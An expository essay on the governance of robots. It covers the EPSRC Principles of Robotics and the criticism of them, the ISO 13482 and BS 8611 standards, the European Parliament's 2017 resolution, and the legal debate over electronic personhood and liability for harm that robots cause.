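In September 2010 two British research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council, invited experts in technology, industry, law, the arts and social science to a retreat on robotics. Fourteen of them wrote five principles and seven "high-level messages", which the EPSRC put online in 2011. The text first appeared in a journal as *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016), with only minor editorial corrections.

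The funders had not asked for a document. In *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (2016), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, one of the fourteen, recalls that the academics wanted something to show for their time. The funders worried that the British public might reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food. The high-level messages reflect this worry, and one commits the authors to contacting journalists who publish erroneous stories.

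In paraphrase, the five principles are:

1. Robots are tools with many uses. Nobody should design one solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except in the interests of national security.
2. Humans are the responsible agents. They should design and operate robots, as far as is practicable, to comply with existing law and with fundamental rights and freedoms, including privacy.
3. Robots are products, and designers should follow processes that ensure they are safe and secure.
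4. Robots are manufactured things. Designers should not use deception to exploit vulnerable users, who should be able to see that a robot is a machine.
5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

According to Bryson, the first three principles correct Asimov's laws. His First Law addresses the robot, but the British group thought a robot could not be responsible for killing anyone, so they addressed the people who might design it as a weapon. Most of those present would have preferred a flat ban, but armies were already using robots, and the group accepted that a principle everyone knew to be false would deprive the whole list of influence. The second principle replaces the robot's duty to obey with a human duty to keep robots within the law. The third protects people from badly made robots, rather than having robots protect themselves. The group deleted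 a phrase that would have let owners equip robots to defend themselves, for example with electric shocks against thieves.

The commentary printed with the principles is more useful than the principles alone. For the second principle, it discusses a robot that watches a vulnerable person around the clock and sends the data to a hospital. It recommends that designers weigh the medical benefit against the person's privacy and right to refuse treatment, and that they keep the data only for a limited time.

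Under the fifth principle, Boden and colleagues compared robots with cars, whose keepers are on a public register in Britain, and with dogs and cats, whose owners did not have to register at the time. They preferred the model for cars. An alternative was a searchable online licence naming the maker and the person who acquired the robot. A patient dropped by a lifting robot would then have at least one name to start with, but she would still have to prove her case under ordinary liability law. Boden and colleagues left that law as it was, although they thought lawmakers might clarify it or require insurance.

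### The critics and Bryson's answers

Britain's main learned society for AI research held a workshop in Sheffield on 4 April 2016 to review the principles for their fifth anniversary. The organisers invited commentaries and accepted all fourteen they received.

The philosopher Vincent Müller agreed with the general direction of the principles but thought they confused law with ethics. In *Legal vs. ethical obligations*, Müller (2017) argues that a designer who reads that robots "should" be safe may take this as advice, when product law already requires it and a penalty may follow. He found the phrase "as far as is practicable" especially odd, since people are not normally free to obey the law only when it is practicable. He also thought that a document that mostly repeats existing law was a missed chance to require more. He objected to the fifth principle's reference to "the person" responsible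 because a user, a seller and a manufacturer can all be liable at once.

The last point is a flaw of wording, because Boden and colleagues say in their commentary that designer and user may share liability. The larger objection is harder to dismiss. Boden and colleagues repeated existing law on purpose, explaining that designers are not lawyers and need reminding of it. Bryson described the overall aim as making clear that responsibility for robots was no different from responsibility for other manufactured goods. But a reminder is more useful when readers can tell which parts are compulsory, and Müller's proposal to separate those parts from the rest would have been easy to adopt.

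Tony Prescott, a Sheffield roboticist who chaired the workshop, attacked the premise that robots are just tools. In *Robots are not just tools* (Prescott 2017), he concedes that most robots today are little more than tools, but argues that the drafters wrongly inferred from this what robots must always be. He separates what a robot is from how people see it. People may care about a machine even when it is plainly a machine. Viewers of a famous 1944 animation saw motives and personalities in a few moving geometric shapes, and owners of Sony's robot dog have mourned it. Machines might also one day have psychological capacities, perhaps including the ability to suffer, and people who are sure that robots are only tools might fail to notice. Prescott discloses that he is a director of a company that develops companion robots, which a strict reading of the fourth principle could restrict.

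Bryson addressed both lines of criticism at the same workshop, though she did not name Prescott. Some critics say a companion robot must deceive people to comfort them, and she replied that this should be tested by experiment. People become attached to characters in novels without believing that they exist, so it seems unlikely that attachment requires deception. Prescott says much the same about films and plays. The two therefore disagree less about the fourth principle than they appear to in their papers, since a lonely patient can enjoy a robot's company and still know, or be able to find out, what it is.

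Bryson and Prescott do disagree about future machines. Bryson considers a robot an artefact by definition, because people make it and decide what goes into it. She accepts that engineers might be able to build one that suffers, but thinks doing so would be as unethical as fitting a car with faulty brakes. She argues that because robots are property and it is wrong to own a person, nobody should manufacture a robot that resembles a person in the ways that matter morally. This is a coherent policy for manufacturers, but it does not fully answer Prescott, whose concerns include someone building such a robot without realising it. Manufacturers would find the policy hard to follow without some way of recognising a machine that suffers.

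Other contributors addressed definitions. Boddington (2017), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, observed that what counts as safe depends on how one describes the robot's task. A robot may be very safe if its job is to move a patient from bed to chair, but the ward may be less safe than before if the nurse who used to do the lifting also looked for pressure sores. Voiculescu's *Reflections on the EPSRC Principles of Robotics* found no clear yet flexible definition of a robot in the document. Szollosy (2017), in *EPSRC Principles of Robotics*, judged that the group had failed to produce lasting principles because it lacked an adequate understanding of what it is to be human.

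The workshop voted on fourteen amendments and comments. Prescott and Szollosy (2017), in *Ethical principles of robotics*, report that nine passed, although their breakdown of the majorities accounts for only seven. Participants agreed unanimously that the principles should be amended "through a thorough and inclusive process". Bryson was wary of this. She knew of no author who was entirely happy with the text, but she thought policy documents should be difficult to change, and that this one should be replaced only through a process with at least as much public and expert investment. The version printed afterwards left the principles unchanged, and by then a committee had already used them elsewhere.

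### From guidelines to standards

Technical standards are usually voluntary documents in which experts set out agreed requirements, test methods or practices. In 2014, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 13482, the first international safety standard for personal care robots. It covers machines that touch people, such as walking aids and robots that carry someone, and addresses the physical hazards of that contact. A companion report on test methods followed in 2020.

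The Japan Automobile Research Institute (JARI) belonged to the ISO working group that drafted the standard. It pressed for the use of Japanese research results and proposed a detailed test method. In the same period, the state research agency NEDO was running a programme on robots for daily living, with final targets for fiscal year 2013, according to its project file *生活支援ロボット実用化プロジェクト*.

None of this proves that the 2007 guidelines influenced ISO 13482. No known document shows its drafters crediting them, and a resemblance between the two would be weak evidence because the Japanese ministry and the ISO group could both have taken the method from existing international machinery standards. Under those standards, manufacturers were already expected to design out hazards first, guard against the rest, and warn users of what remained. The documented contribution is the later research and testing,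 and the guidelines may only have prepared Japanese industry for that work.

The British case is much better documented. The British Standards Institution (BSI) published BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design and application of robots, in April 2016. Boden and colleagues state that it incorporates their principles. Bryson (2016), who observed two or three of the committee's meetings, described the guide as heavily influenced by the principles and gave much of the credit to Alan Winfield, who co-wrote them and was also in BSI's working group. According to the University of the West of England's *Robot ethics to ethical robots*, the principles prompted BSI to form the group.

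These sources all have a stake in the question. The university, Winfield's employer, wrote its account for a national assessment that rewards research with influence outside academia. But the standard's wording confirms the link to the EPSRC principles. According to Process Online's *Official standard for robot ethics released*, the standard opens with broad ethical principles, and the first two match the EPSRC's almost word for word. That summary omits the EPSRC's national security exception to the ban on designing robots to kill.

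The committee then added a procedure, which the principles had lacked. In *Ethical standards in Robotics and AI*, Winfield describes twenty ethical hazards in four groups: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. They include deception, loss of privacy, addiction to a robot and loss of employment. For each hazard, designers get advice on reducing the risk and checking that the measure works. The manufacturer of a lifting robot, for example, might identify its camera as a privacy hazard, replace it with a pressure sensor, and then verify that no images leave the ward. The method resembles the Japanese one but extends it from physical injuries to harms that are much harder to count. BS 8611 leaves physical safety to other standards, and the AI Standards Hub lists ISO 13482 among the references for BS 8611.

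Winfield also asked why anyone would follow a voluntary ethical standard. Licensing authorities can require compliance where safety is at stake, and governments can write it into procurement contracts. A public hospital, for example, could require its robot suppliers to comply with BS 8611. Companies might also comply to win customers, or because their engineers' professional codes encourage it. He offered these as possibilities, not as a record of what buyers had done.

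In March 2023, BSI replaced the 2016 edition with *BS 8611:2023*, which revised the table of hazards and the clauses on ethical measures and verification to make risks easier to identify, after the committee had gathered data on new types of robot. The draft second edition of ISO 13482, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, widens the scope from personal care to service robots in professional and commercial use, but still excludes industrial and medical applications. It would probably cover a robot that lifts residents in a care home, but might not cover one in a hospital if that robot counts as medical equipment. ISO registered the final draft for approval in July 2025 but had not published it by June 2026, when the 2014 edition was still current.

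In 2023 Bryson claimed a wider legacy for the British principles, writing that the principles on AI that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development adopted in 2019 are essentially the same five, with one on human wellbeing in place of the one on weapons. The two sets do overlap on safety, transparency and accountability, but many groups had reached those ideas by 2019, and she cites no drafting record as evidence of influence. The same caution applies to the code for engineers attached to the European Parliament's 2017 resolution. In Robohub's *Thoughts on the EU's draft report on robotics*, Winfield welcomed its insistence that humans are the responsible agents, as the British group had held in 2010, but did not say that the Parliament took the idea from the group.

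Japan returned to robot guidance on 23 July 2026, when a robotics group at its AI Safety Institute issued *AI ロボティクスに関するセーフティ評価観点ガイド*, a guide to evaluating the safety of robots that run on AI.

| Text | Author | Legal force | Addressee | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Robot Declaration, 2004 | Organisers of the Fukuoka robot fair | None | Industry and government | None known |
| Roboethics Roadmap, 2006–2007 | Experts convened by EURON | None | Researchers | None known |
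| Safety guidelines for next-generation robots, 2007 | Japan's economy ministry | None; official guidance | Mainly manufacturers | Link to ISO 13482 (2014) plausible but undocumented |
| Principles of Robotics, 2011 | Fourteen experts convened by two research councils | None | Designers, builders and users | BS 8611 (2016, revised 2023) |

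## How the European Parliament came to propose electronic persons, 2012 to 2017

The European Parliament started from the question of compensation, which the Japanese and British guidelines left largely to existing law. On 16 February 2017 it adopted a resolution of 68 numbered paragraphs on civil law rules for robots and artificial intelligence, with an ethics charter attached. Only one item in one paragraph dealt with electronic persons, and there Parliament asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to study them. The idea had been in the draft since May 2016, but members weakened it considerably before the vote.

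### From RoboLaw to the committee's report

The EU had already funded legal research on robots through RoboLaw, a project that the Sant'Anna School in Pisa coordinated from 2012 to 2014. The project studied driverless cars, surgical robots, prostheses and care robots. Its researchers treated robots as objects in law. They accepted that a legislature might one day give some robots legal personality, but only as a practical device, as legislatures do with companies.

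In January 2015 the Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs set up a working group on robotics and AI. Mady Delvaux, a socialist from Luxembourg, became the rapporteur, the member who drafts a text for a committee and steers it to a vote. She presented her draft at the end of May 2016.

Delvaux's draft went further than the text the Parliament eventually adopted. She described electronic persons "with specific rights and obligations", including the obligation to pay for damage. She also suggested a compensation fund that could take in money people paid a robot for its services, donated to it or invested on its behalf. Such a robot would have had an income and assets, rather like a small company. This made the draft more coherent than the final version, in which an electronic person would owe compensation but had no stated way to earn the money.

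Both the rights and the earnings disappeared during the negotiations. The English version of the adopted resolution still has a trace of the earnings. It describes a fund that would "not only" guarantee compensation for uninsured damage, but the sentence has no "but also".

The committee had also commissioned a study from Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France, who delivered it in October 2016. She called legal personality for robots "as unhelpful as it is inappropriate". She argued that a company acts through the people behind it, and that a robot would need people behind it too, so the new status would add nothing. When the committee voted about three months later, it kept the item on electronic persons in weaker form. Nevejans helped to organise the 2018 open letter against the idea.

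Six other committees gave opinions on the draft. Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation, lists 926 amendments to the file. On 12 January 2017 the Legal Affairs Committee adopted the revised report by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The margin is weak evidence of support for electronic persons, since members voted on the whole report.

### Six options for compensation

The European Parliament's resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) opens with recitals, which state the reasons for what follows. In them, members argued that the more autonomous robots become, the less anyone can regard them as simple tools, and that the traditional rules will not suffice once robots make autonomous decisions, because those rules would not identify who has to pay.

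That is an overstatement, which the recitals themselves partly correct. Two recitals earlier, members had accepted that manufacturers, operators, owners or users could be strictly liable for what a robot does, and strict liability does identify who has to pay. They also wrote, incorrectly, that the 1985 product liability directive covers only a robot's manufacturing defects, when its safety test applies equally to dangerous designs. They correctly pointed out that the victim has to prove the defect.

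The Parliament asked the Commission to propose a law on the legal questions that it could foresee arising in the next 10 to 15 years. The law should not restrict what victims could recover merely because a machine had caused the harm, except where only property was damaged. The Commission would first have to evaluate strict liability and what members called a "risk management" approach as possible foundations for the law. The risk management approach would hold liable whoever was able to minimise the risk and deal with its effects. If a care robot drops a patient, the liable party might be the manufacturer, if a software update could have prevented the fall, or the hospital, if a mattress beside the bed could have softened it.

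In paragraph 56, the Parliament held that, at least for the present, "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot". Each person's liability should be proportional to the instructions they had given the robot and to the robot's autonomy. The longer a robot's training, the greater its trainer's responsibility should be.

A court would struggle to apply this rule. Suppose nurses spend eight months teaching a robot to lift patients, and in the ninth month its arms open too soon. The rule would assign a large share of the liability to the nurses' employer. But members added that skills from training should not be confused with skills a robot learned by itself. If the robot discovered the dangerous grip by itself, the employer's share should presumably shrink, and the paragraph does not settle who would be liable for the rest. The court would also need an expert who could tell the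 two kinds of skill apart in the same machine.

Insurance avoids some of this difficulty. In the next two paragraphs, members suggested compulsory motor insurance as a possible model, with a fund for cases where no cover exists. They noted that motor insurance covers human acts and failures, whereas a scheme for robots should take account of everyone in the chain who might be responsible.

Paragraph 59 then lists the legal solutions that the Commission should "explore, analyse and consider" when it assessed the impact of a future law:

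- (a) compulsory insurance for particular categories of robot, which producers or owners would buy;
- (b) a compensation fund for damage that no insurance covers;
- (c) limited liability for manufacturers, programmers, owners or users who contribute to a fund or jointly take out insurance;
- (d) a choice between one general fund and separate funds for each category of robot, and between a single fee when a robot goes on the market and regular payments during its lifetime;
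- (e) a registration number linking each robot to its fund, so that anyone dealing with the robot could look up the contributors and the limits of the fund's liability for property damage;
- (f) "in the long run", a specific legal status, so that at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots could be electronic persons "responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

The first five options could work without the sixth, which would make the robot a legal person. For example, a registered robot might drop a patient, whose injury costs €300,000, and wreck a €40,000 scanner belonging to a leasing company. If the register sets a limit of €25,000 for property damage, the leasing company recovers €25,000 under the scheme. The patient's claim has no such limit. If the insurance policy pays the patient at most €200,000, the fund pays the other €100,000.

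Option (c), however, could leave the patient without full compensation. If the fund holds only €60,000 and the manufacturer has limited liability because it contributed, she is €40,000 short. She still has a right to the full amount, but she may have nobody to collect the rest from. Members had ruled out special limits on what injured people may claim and then asked the Commission to study limits on what contributors must pay, without explaining how to reconcile the two.

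In paragraph 65, the Parliament formally requested a directive that follows the recommendations in an annex. There it recommended common definitions of smart robots, an EU-wide register, compulsory insurance and a supplementary fund. The term "electronic persons" does not occur in the annex. The Parliament asked the Commission to study that status but did not include it in the legislation it requested.

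In the annex, members recommended that investigators have access to a robot's source code, input data and construction details when they need them to explain an accident. This access would probably have helped the patient more than any new defendant to sue. Elsewhere in the resolution, members proposed that advanced robots carry a "black box" recording their operations and the logic behind their decisions. With both, an expert witness would have a much better chance of finding out why the arms opened.

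### The charter and the agency

The annex also contains a Charter on Robotics, which the Parliament wrote with the help of its scientific foresight unit. Like the Korean draft of 2007, it covers both makers and users of robots. It consists of a code of conduct for robotics engineers, a code for research ethics committees, and model licences for designers and users.

The engineers' code is voluntary. Under it, funding bodies should request a risk assessment with every research proposal, and humans are the responsible agents. Its first principles are the four that medical ethicists commonly use: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. Two of these are worded like Asimov's laws, as rules for robots, which "should act in the best interests of humans" and should not harm a human. Yet in a recital of the same resolution, members had explained that Asimov's laws must be addressed to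 designers, producers and operators because nobody can convert the laws into machine code.

The code is better where it is more technical. Under its recommendations, engineers should program robots with a model of which actions are reversible and how to reverse them, so that a user can return to the last good state after a mistake. This suits a robot that sorts boxes, but a robot that lifts people cannot undo dropping someone. For that robot, the valuable part of the model is the list of irreversible actions, which an engineer could use to add an extra check before the robot opens its arms.

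Under the second code, ethics committees should be independent of the research they review, include both men and women, and combine scientific, philosophical or legal, and lay views. They should follow approved studies until completion and consider withdrawing approval if researchers behave unethically. Under the designers' licence, designers should obtain a committee's favourable opinion before they test a robot in a real environment. They should also build in kill switches, make the robot's decisions traceable, and ensure that people can recognise it as a robot.

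Users may not turn a robot into a weapon or collect personal information without explicit consent. They should consider other people's privacy, which includes switching off video monitors during intimate procedures. These rules are sensible for a nursing home, but the document is hardly a licence, since no authority would issue it or could withdraw it. Its first line permits people to use a robot "without risk or fear of physical or psychological harm", which is a promise someone else would have to make rather than a permission. *Do robots have rights?*, a note on the resolution by the law firm CMS, observed that the principles were very broad and that it was entirely open what form they might take in law.

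Members also asked the Commission to consider a European Agency for Robotics and Artificial Intelligence, with a proper budget and a staff of regulators and outside technical and ethical experts. It would advise public authorities, monitor how different sectors used robots, recommend regulation where appropriate, and perhaps run the register. Alan Winfield, the British roboticist, thought this "not a moment too soon". On Robohub, he compared robots with airliners, which people trust partly because regulators certify them and investigators examine every crash. His comparison supports certification and accident investigation more than a single agency for all robots. A body responsible for drones, surgical machines and vacuum cleaners would need several kinds of expertise that existing regulators had.

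### The debate and the vote

The full Parliament debated the report on 15 February 2017. Delvaux began by assuring members that robots were not human and that nobody intended to treat them as such, according to the verbatim record, the European Parliament's *A robotikára vonatkozó polgári jogi szabályok (vita)* (2017) ("Civil law rules on robotics (debate)"). Therese Comodini Cachia, speaking for the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), thought this was the only point on which the report was prescriptive.

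It did not reassure the opponents. Dita Charanzová, a Czech liberal, dismissed electronic persons as "pure science fiction" and also rejected the agency. Arne Gericke, a German conservative, likened the report to a cheap pulp novel. He challenged Delvaux to explain paragraph 56, which he claimed contained the passage on electronic persons he was quoting, but that paragraph places responsibility on a human. Evelyn Regner, an Austrian socialist, reminded him that companies have legal personality too and asked whether he had read the report.

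Other objections were more practical. Gilles Lebreton, of the French far right, wanted to go no further than compulsory insurance and a guarantee fund, because he feared that legal personality would free manufacturers and users from responsibility. Marijana Petir, a Croatian member of the EPP, shared this fear and had tabled amendments against the status. Pavel Svoboda, also of the EPP, supported the report as a whole but not the new legal status or the passage on basic income, which he thought too far from the foreseeable future. Jan Philipp Albrecht, of the Greens, insisted that a natural or legal person must stand behind every decision a robot makes.

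Delvaux replied at the end that the report asked the Commission to examine all the legal solutions under discussion and did not call for giving robots legal personality. She was surprised that a parliament would refuse to debate ideas that scholars had published in books. Her reading of the text was correct, but a reader could reasonably conclude that some members liked the one idea the Parliament had singled out by name.

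Parliament voted on the report the next day. The minutes, the European Parliament's *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017) ("Minutes of the sitting of 16 February 2017"), list 28 roll-call votes on the report, 27 of them on amendments or individual passages. The liberals had asked for a separate vote on the electronic persons item, which stayed in the report. Four members withdrew their signatures from five amendments that Gericke had urged colleagues to support, and one of the five lapsed because it no longer had the required 38 backers.

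A seventh option in paragraph 59 is missing from the adopted text, after the liberals and the EPP both asked for a separate vote on it. Under this option, the Commission would have considered a way for consumers to claim compensation collectively from manufacturers of malfunctioning machines. It might have been the most useful option on the list for a hundred patients with the same faulty robot and modest injuries, since none of them could easily afford an expert witness alone.

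The larger dispute was over jobs. In the first half of paragraph 44 of its report, the committee asked the Commission to analyse how different scenarios would affect social security systems. In the second half, it called for a debate on new employment models and on the sustainability of tax and welfare systems, including a possible general basic income. The liberals and the EPP requested separate votes on the two halves, and only the first is in the adopted resolution.

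The adopted resolution also left out a tax on robots. Delvaux's 2016 draft had approached the idea cautiously, suggesting that companies report how much robots and AI contributed to their results, for the purposes of taxation and social security contributions. The resolution left out this reporting duty too. In the debate, Regner was open to a robot tax as one way to share the gains from automation. Kaja Kallas, an Estonian liberal, warned that a tax would drive engineers elsewhere and leave Europeans using robots instead of creating them.

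The robot industry had argued that the fear behind these proposals was mistaken. The International Federation of Robotics pointed to countries and sectors with many robots and high employment, such as the German car industry (Insurance Journal, 2017). That correlation does not show that robots create jobs, since successful manufacturers can afford both more robots and more workers. The proposal also did not depend on predicting mass unemployment. Delvaux had told members that nobody could know whether robots would destroy more jobs than they created, and that she wanted to prepare for different outcomes. After the vote, she complained on Twitter of a "coalition of the right, which refuses an open debate" (Agence Europe, *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income*).

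The resolution passed by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. The European Parliament (2017) gave these figures in a press release that afternoon, and Agence Europe reported the same result. The European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics* (2017), a summary in its online database of procedures, gives a different count of 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions, which Parltrack repeats. The summary's writer may have copied the result of one of the other 27 roll calls, but that is a guess.

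The exact number of votes mattered because Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows the Parliament to ask the Commission for a legislative proposal only if a majority of all its members agree, not just a majority of those voting. An abstention therefore had the same effect as a vote against. With 751 seats, the Parliament needed 376 votes, and the resolution received 20 more than that. The figures in the database would also have been enough.

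With few exceptions, only the Commission can introduce EU legislation, so the Parliament had to request a proposal under Article 225. The Commission may decline such a request, but it has to give reasons. A law of the kind the Parliament wanted also needs the agreement of the Council, where national governments sit. Carlos Moedas, the commissioner for research, had already sounded cautious in the debate. He listed existing EU laws that applied to robots and told members that their proposals needed broader consultation before the Commission could draw conclusions about legislation.

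### The headlines

Winfield regretted that most news stories about the committee's vote had led with "personhood", because he thought the report had many other merits, above all the code for engineers. His complaint is fair, but the early coverage was more varied than he suggests. European Sources Online's *Initiative on civil law rules on robotics and artificial intelligence* lists four headlines about the January vote. The BBC's was about robots' legal status and kill switches, EurActiv's was about "free cash" for people whose jobs were under threat, and those from Euronews and Politico did not mention legal status. After the plenary vote, Agence Europe led with the defeat of basic income.

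Campaigners and lawyers did more to focus attention on personhood. *Delvaux report adopted* (2017), from the French bioethics news site Gènéthique, reported that members had voted to create a legal identity for robots. Drawing on the campaign group Europe for Family, it warned that manufacturers, users, designers and owners would all escape responsibility. It gave the result as 313 votes to 285, which matches neither of the Parliament's own counts for the resolution. CMS explained the proposal accurately but chose a title about whether robots have rights, although the adopted text gives them none.

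In their press release, *Robots and artificial intelligence*, the Greens/EFA group tried to draw attention instead to liability rules, open standards, legal access to source code and the proposed agency. Few people outside the field were likely to argue about open standards. The passages on basic income, which had drawn some attention away from personhood in January, were no longer in the resolution, so personhood was the most provocative idea left. Members had qualified it with "in the long run", but the phrase "electronic persons" was much easier to remember.

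## The dispute over electronic personhood and liability

Members of the European Parliament offered little argument for electronic personhood in their resolution except that existing law might leave nobody to pay for harm caused by robots. Legal scholars had been developing fuller arguments since the early 1990s, the best of which concern making it easier for injured people to claim compensation. In 2018 a group of experts told the European Commission in an open letter that the status was inappropriate, and some added that manufacturers would use it to escape liability. This fear is justified if the victim can claim only the robot's own money. If the people and companies behind the robot remain liable, the victim is protected, but the status adds little.

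### The case for a single defendant

If a care robot drops a patient, she may have to sue the manufacturer, the hospital and the nursing agency. The manufacturer may also blame the firm that wrote the control software. Each defendant gains by blaming the others, while the patient pays for expert witnesses. If the robot were a legal person that was strictly liable for injuries and had its own fund, she could make one claim, prove that the robot injured her, and collect compensation. The companies could argue later, at their own expense, about who should refill the fund.

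Supporters say the law took a similar step long ago for companies. In *Europe divided over robot 'personhood'* (Delcker, 2018), the Milan corporate lawyer Stefania Lucchetti thought that suing the manufacturer or owner would stop working once robots were fully autonomous, and that the EU should give robots a legal personality "like companies have". Delcker traces the idea to Pope Innocent IV, who granted personhood to monasteries in the 13th century.

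The precedent shows that a legislature could make a robot a legal person, but not where the robot would get any money. The American legal scholar Lawrence Solum answered that question long before the Parliament took up the subject. Solum (1992), in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, imagined a program that manages a trust, a fund that a trustee administers for the benefit of others. At first the program only advises a human trustee. Then people who set up trusts begin to order the trustee to follow its advice, because trustees who override it get worse results. Finally someone wants to save the trustee's fee by appointing the program itself.

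One objection is that a trustee who invests carelessly must make good the loss, and the program owns nothing. Solum replied that it could buy insurance, perhaps more cheaply than a human trustee, and could then in practice bear both the duty and the liability. He acknowledged that insurers may refuse to pay for intentional wrongdoing and that nobody can jail a program. But a program incapable of embezzling needs no deterrent, and criminal law already applies to companies, which nobody can jail either. Fining a company hurts its owners, and Solum thought punishing an AI might affect its owners similarly.

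His example suits legal personhood unusually well, because somebody has to hold the trust's property and by the last stage no human trustee is left to do it. A hospital's lifting robot, by contrast, has an owner, who could take out the same insurance policy.

In *Artificial Agents*, Samir Chopra, who taught computer science, and Laurence White, who worked for Britain's financial regulator, reached a sceptical conclusion about contracts made by programs that buy and sell for someone else. Suppose a program with authority to spend €500 orders goods for €5,000. If the law treats the program as a tool, its operator has to pay. If the program is a legal person, the operator is not liable, and the seller can sue the program for exceeding its authority.

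Chopra and White decided that personhood was neither necessary nor desirable for contracts made through a computer program. It was unclear whether a swarm of identical programs would be one person or many, and a register to settle this might cost more than it was worth. The program would also need assets, which they suggested it could earn through "ordinary gainful employment". Their comparison shows that making the program a person shifted the loss from the operator, who chose to use it, to the seller, who did not. Supporters of personhood tend to overlook this shift.

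In their 2011 book *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, Chopra and White argued for the legal personhood of artificial agents. They distinguished dependent personhood, like that of a child or company, which acts through others, from independent personhood.

In a 2007 lecture, *Rights of Non-humans?*, the German legal scholar Gunther Teubner called the personification of non-humans "a political necessity for the future" (Teubner, 2007). He later proposed a much narrower status than that phrase suggests. *Digital Personhood?* (Teubner, 2018) rejected complete legal personality for software and proposed giving each type of system only the capacities its role requires. A program that makes contracts for a company could bind the company. If the program misbehaved, its own conduct would count as a breach of duty, and the company would be liable.

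This would help the patient considerably, because she could point to the robot's bad lift as the breach instead of having to find a careless nurse or engineer. The hospital would then owe her compensation. Where people and machines work together too closely to separate their contributions, Teubner would make the human-machine association liable as a whole. If many connected systems cause damage that nobody can trace to any of them, a "risk pool" defined by law would pay. A legislature would still have to decide who contributes to it. *Teilrechtsfähigkeit for Autonomous Systems* (Schirmer, 2019) also proposed a "halfway" status, using the German legal term for partial legal capacity.

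Mady Delvaux, who had steered the Parliament's resolution, compared electronic personhood to the legal personality of companies in an interview with Leaders League, *Mady Delvaux-Stehres (European Parliament)* (2018). She credited the proposal to several experts, among them Andrea Bertolini of the Sant'Anna School in Pisa and the Paris lawyer Alain Bensoussan. They were thinking of accidents in which the robot was so autonomous that nobody could be liable, and the status would be used to raise a fund for the victims. Delvaux also acknowledged consumer associations' objection that companies might take bigger risks if they were no longer responsible for their products.

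Limited liability was part of the appeal for some supporters. An article published by the Future of Life Institute (2016) suggested that AI systems might eventually need a separate legal existence, with company-like limits on the liability of their designers, manufacturers and owners, so that society could realize AI's full potential. The argument has some merit, because a small firm facing unlimited claims may never launch a useful robot. But such limits would help manufacturers at the expense of injured people, who would bear any losses the robot's fund could not cover.

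### The open letter of 2018

In early 2018 the Commission was drafting its first communication on AI and robotics. Nathalie Nevejans, the French law lecturer who had advised the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee against electronic personhood, feared that the communication might include legal personality for autonomous robots. She told colleagues this when she asked them to sign a letter she had written "to fight against this drift". She had modelled the letter on one by Elon Musk and already had more than 100 signatories.

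The reported number of signatories varies by date because people could keep signing the letter online. Delcker, who saw the letter before its release, counted 156 experts from 14 countries on 11 April 2018. *Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*, by the Agence Europe journalist Hansens, gives 162 two days later. UP' Magazine's undated *Is there any legal liability for robots?* gives 220, and RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018) gives 257 on 8 June. The signatories included computer scientists, law professors, company heads and health specialists. According to The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction*, they addressed the letter to Commission president Jean-Claude Juncker, among others.

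The signatories wanted European rules for robotics and AI but thought the Parliament had started from the false assertion that nobody could prove liability for damage caused by self-learning robots. They attributed this error to an overestimate of what the most advanced robots could do, a superficial understanding of machine learning, and ideas taken from science fiction and sensational press announcements.

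The signatories were right that humans were still involved in what the robots of 2018 did. At a seminar in Utrecht that May, prompted by the letter, the legal scholars Roeland de Bruijn and Madeleine de Cock Buning also argued that people could still trace the human contribution. But tracing a contribution is easier than proving a defect, and the signatories were too quick to attribute the problem of proof to science fiction.

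The letter's signatories then rejected three possible models for the status. If a robot were treated as a natural person, meaning a human being, it would acquire human rights. If it were treated as a company, it would need human beings to represent and direct it, and the signatories said a robot has none. They said the third model, the trust, was complex, required specialised skills and would not settle who is liable, and that a human trustee would still have to manage the robot as a last resort.

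History supports the signatories' description of companies. The legal scholar Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), traces non-human legal persons from the Roman *universitas*, an early corporate body, through Hindu idols and Islamic endowments to rivers. All acted through human officeholders who could be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced under the law. Avila Negri's *Robot as Legal Person* also criticises the proposal for relying mainly on the example of companies.

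Yet a legislature could refuse to register any electronic person without a named administrator, just as companies must name their directors. The need for a human trustee, which the signatories complained about, would then be a useful safeguard. Nevejans had already made a better objection in her 2016 study, that the status adds nothing if the robot needs people to act for it anyway. The patient could sue the administrator's employer instead.

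Delvaux replied in a press release on 13 April. As Hansens reports, she said that the Parliament had never intended to give robots human rights and had only asked the Commission to study the implications of a legal status. She complained that the experts had read only part of her report, which surprised her because some of them had contributed to the preparatory work. Nevejans had indeed contributed to it. Delvaux herself preferred to make the person best placed to prevent the risk liable. She had told Delcker that the Parliament might eventually conclude that electronic personality was "not a good idea".

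Delvaux was right about the text. The signatories quoted the item on electronic persons as a recommendation and left out the introductory words, which only asked the Commission to explore and consider the idea. The letter was still reasonable as advice on a study, because critics do not have to wait for a legislative proposal and the Commission was due to publish its plans twelve days later.

Some signatories had other doubts. One, who wrote about the issue on the RENFORCE Blog, signed after the Utrecht seminar, having concluded that the item needed more cautious drafting and much more thorough research. At the same seminar, the EU law scholar Sybe de Vries questioned whether the EU had the power to create such a status. The EU might rely on its power to harmonise national laws for the internal market, but it would be difficult to create an entirely new body of civil law for robots on that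 basis.

### What the victim would recover

Several critics were more worried about money than about the abstract three-model argument. Nevejans told Delcker that legal personhood would "erase the responsibility of manufacturers". Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist who signed the letter, called the Parliament's position "a slimy way of manufacturers getting out of their responsibility". Kate Darling, a robot ethicist who did not sign, told Gizmodo that the status would give manufacturers the wrong incentives. She added that people don't hold cats legally responsible, even though cats also make autonomous decisions.

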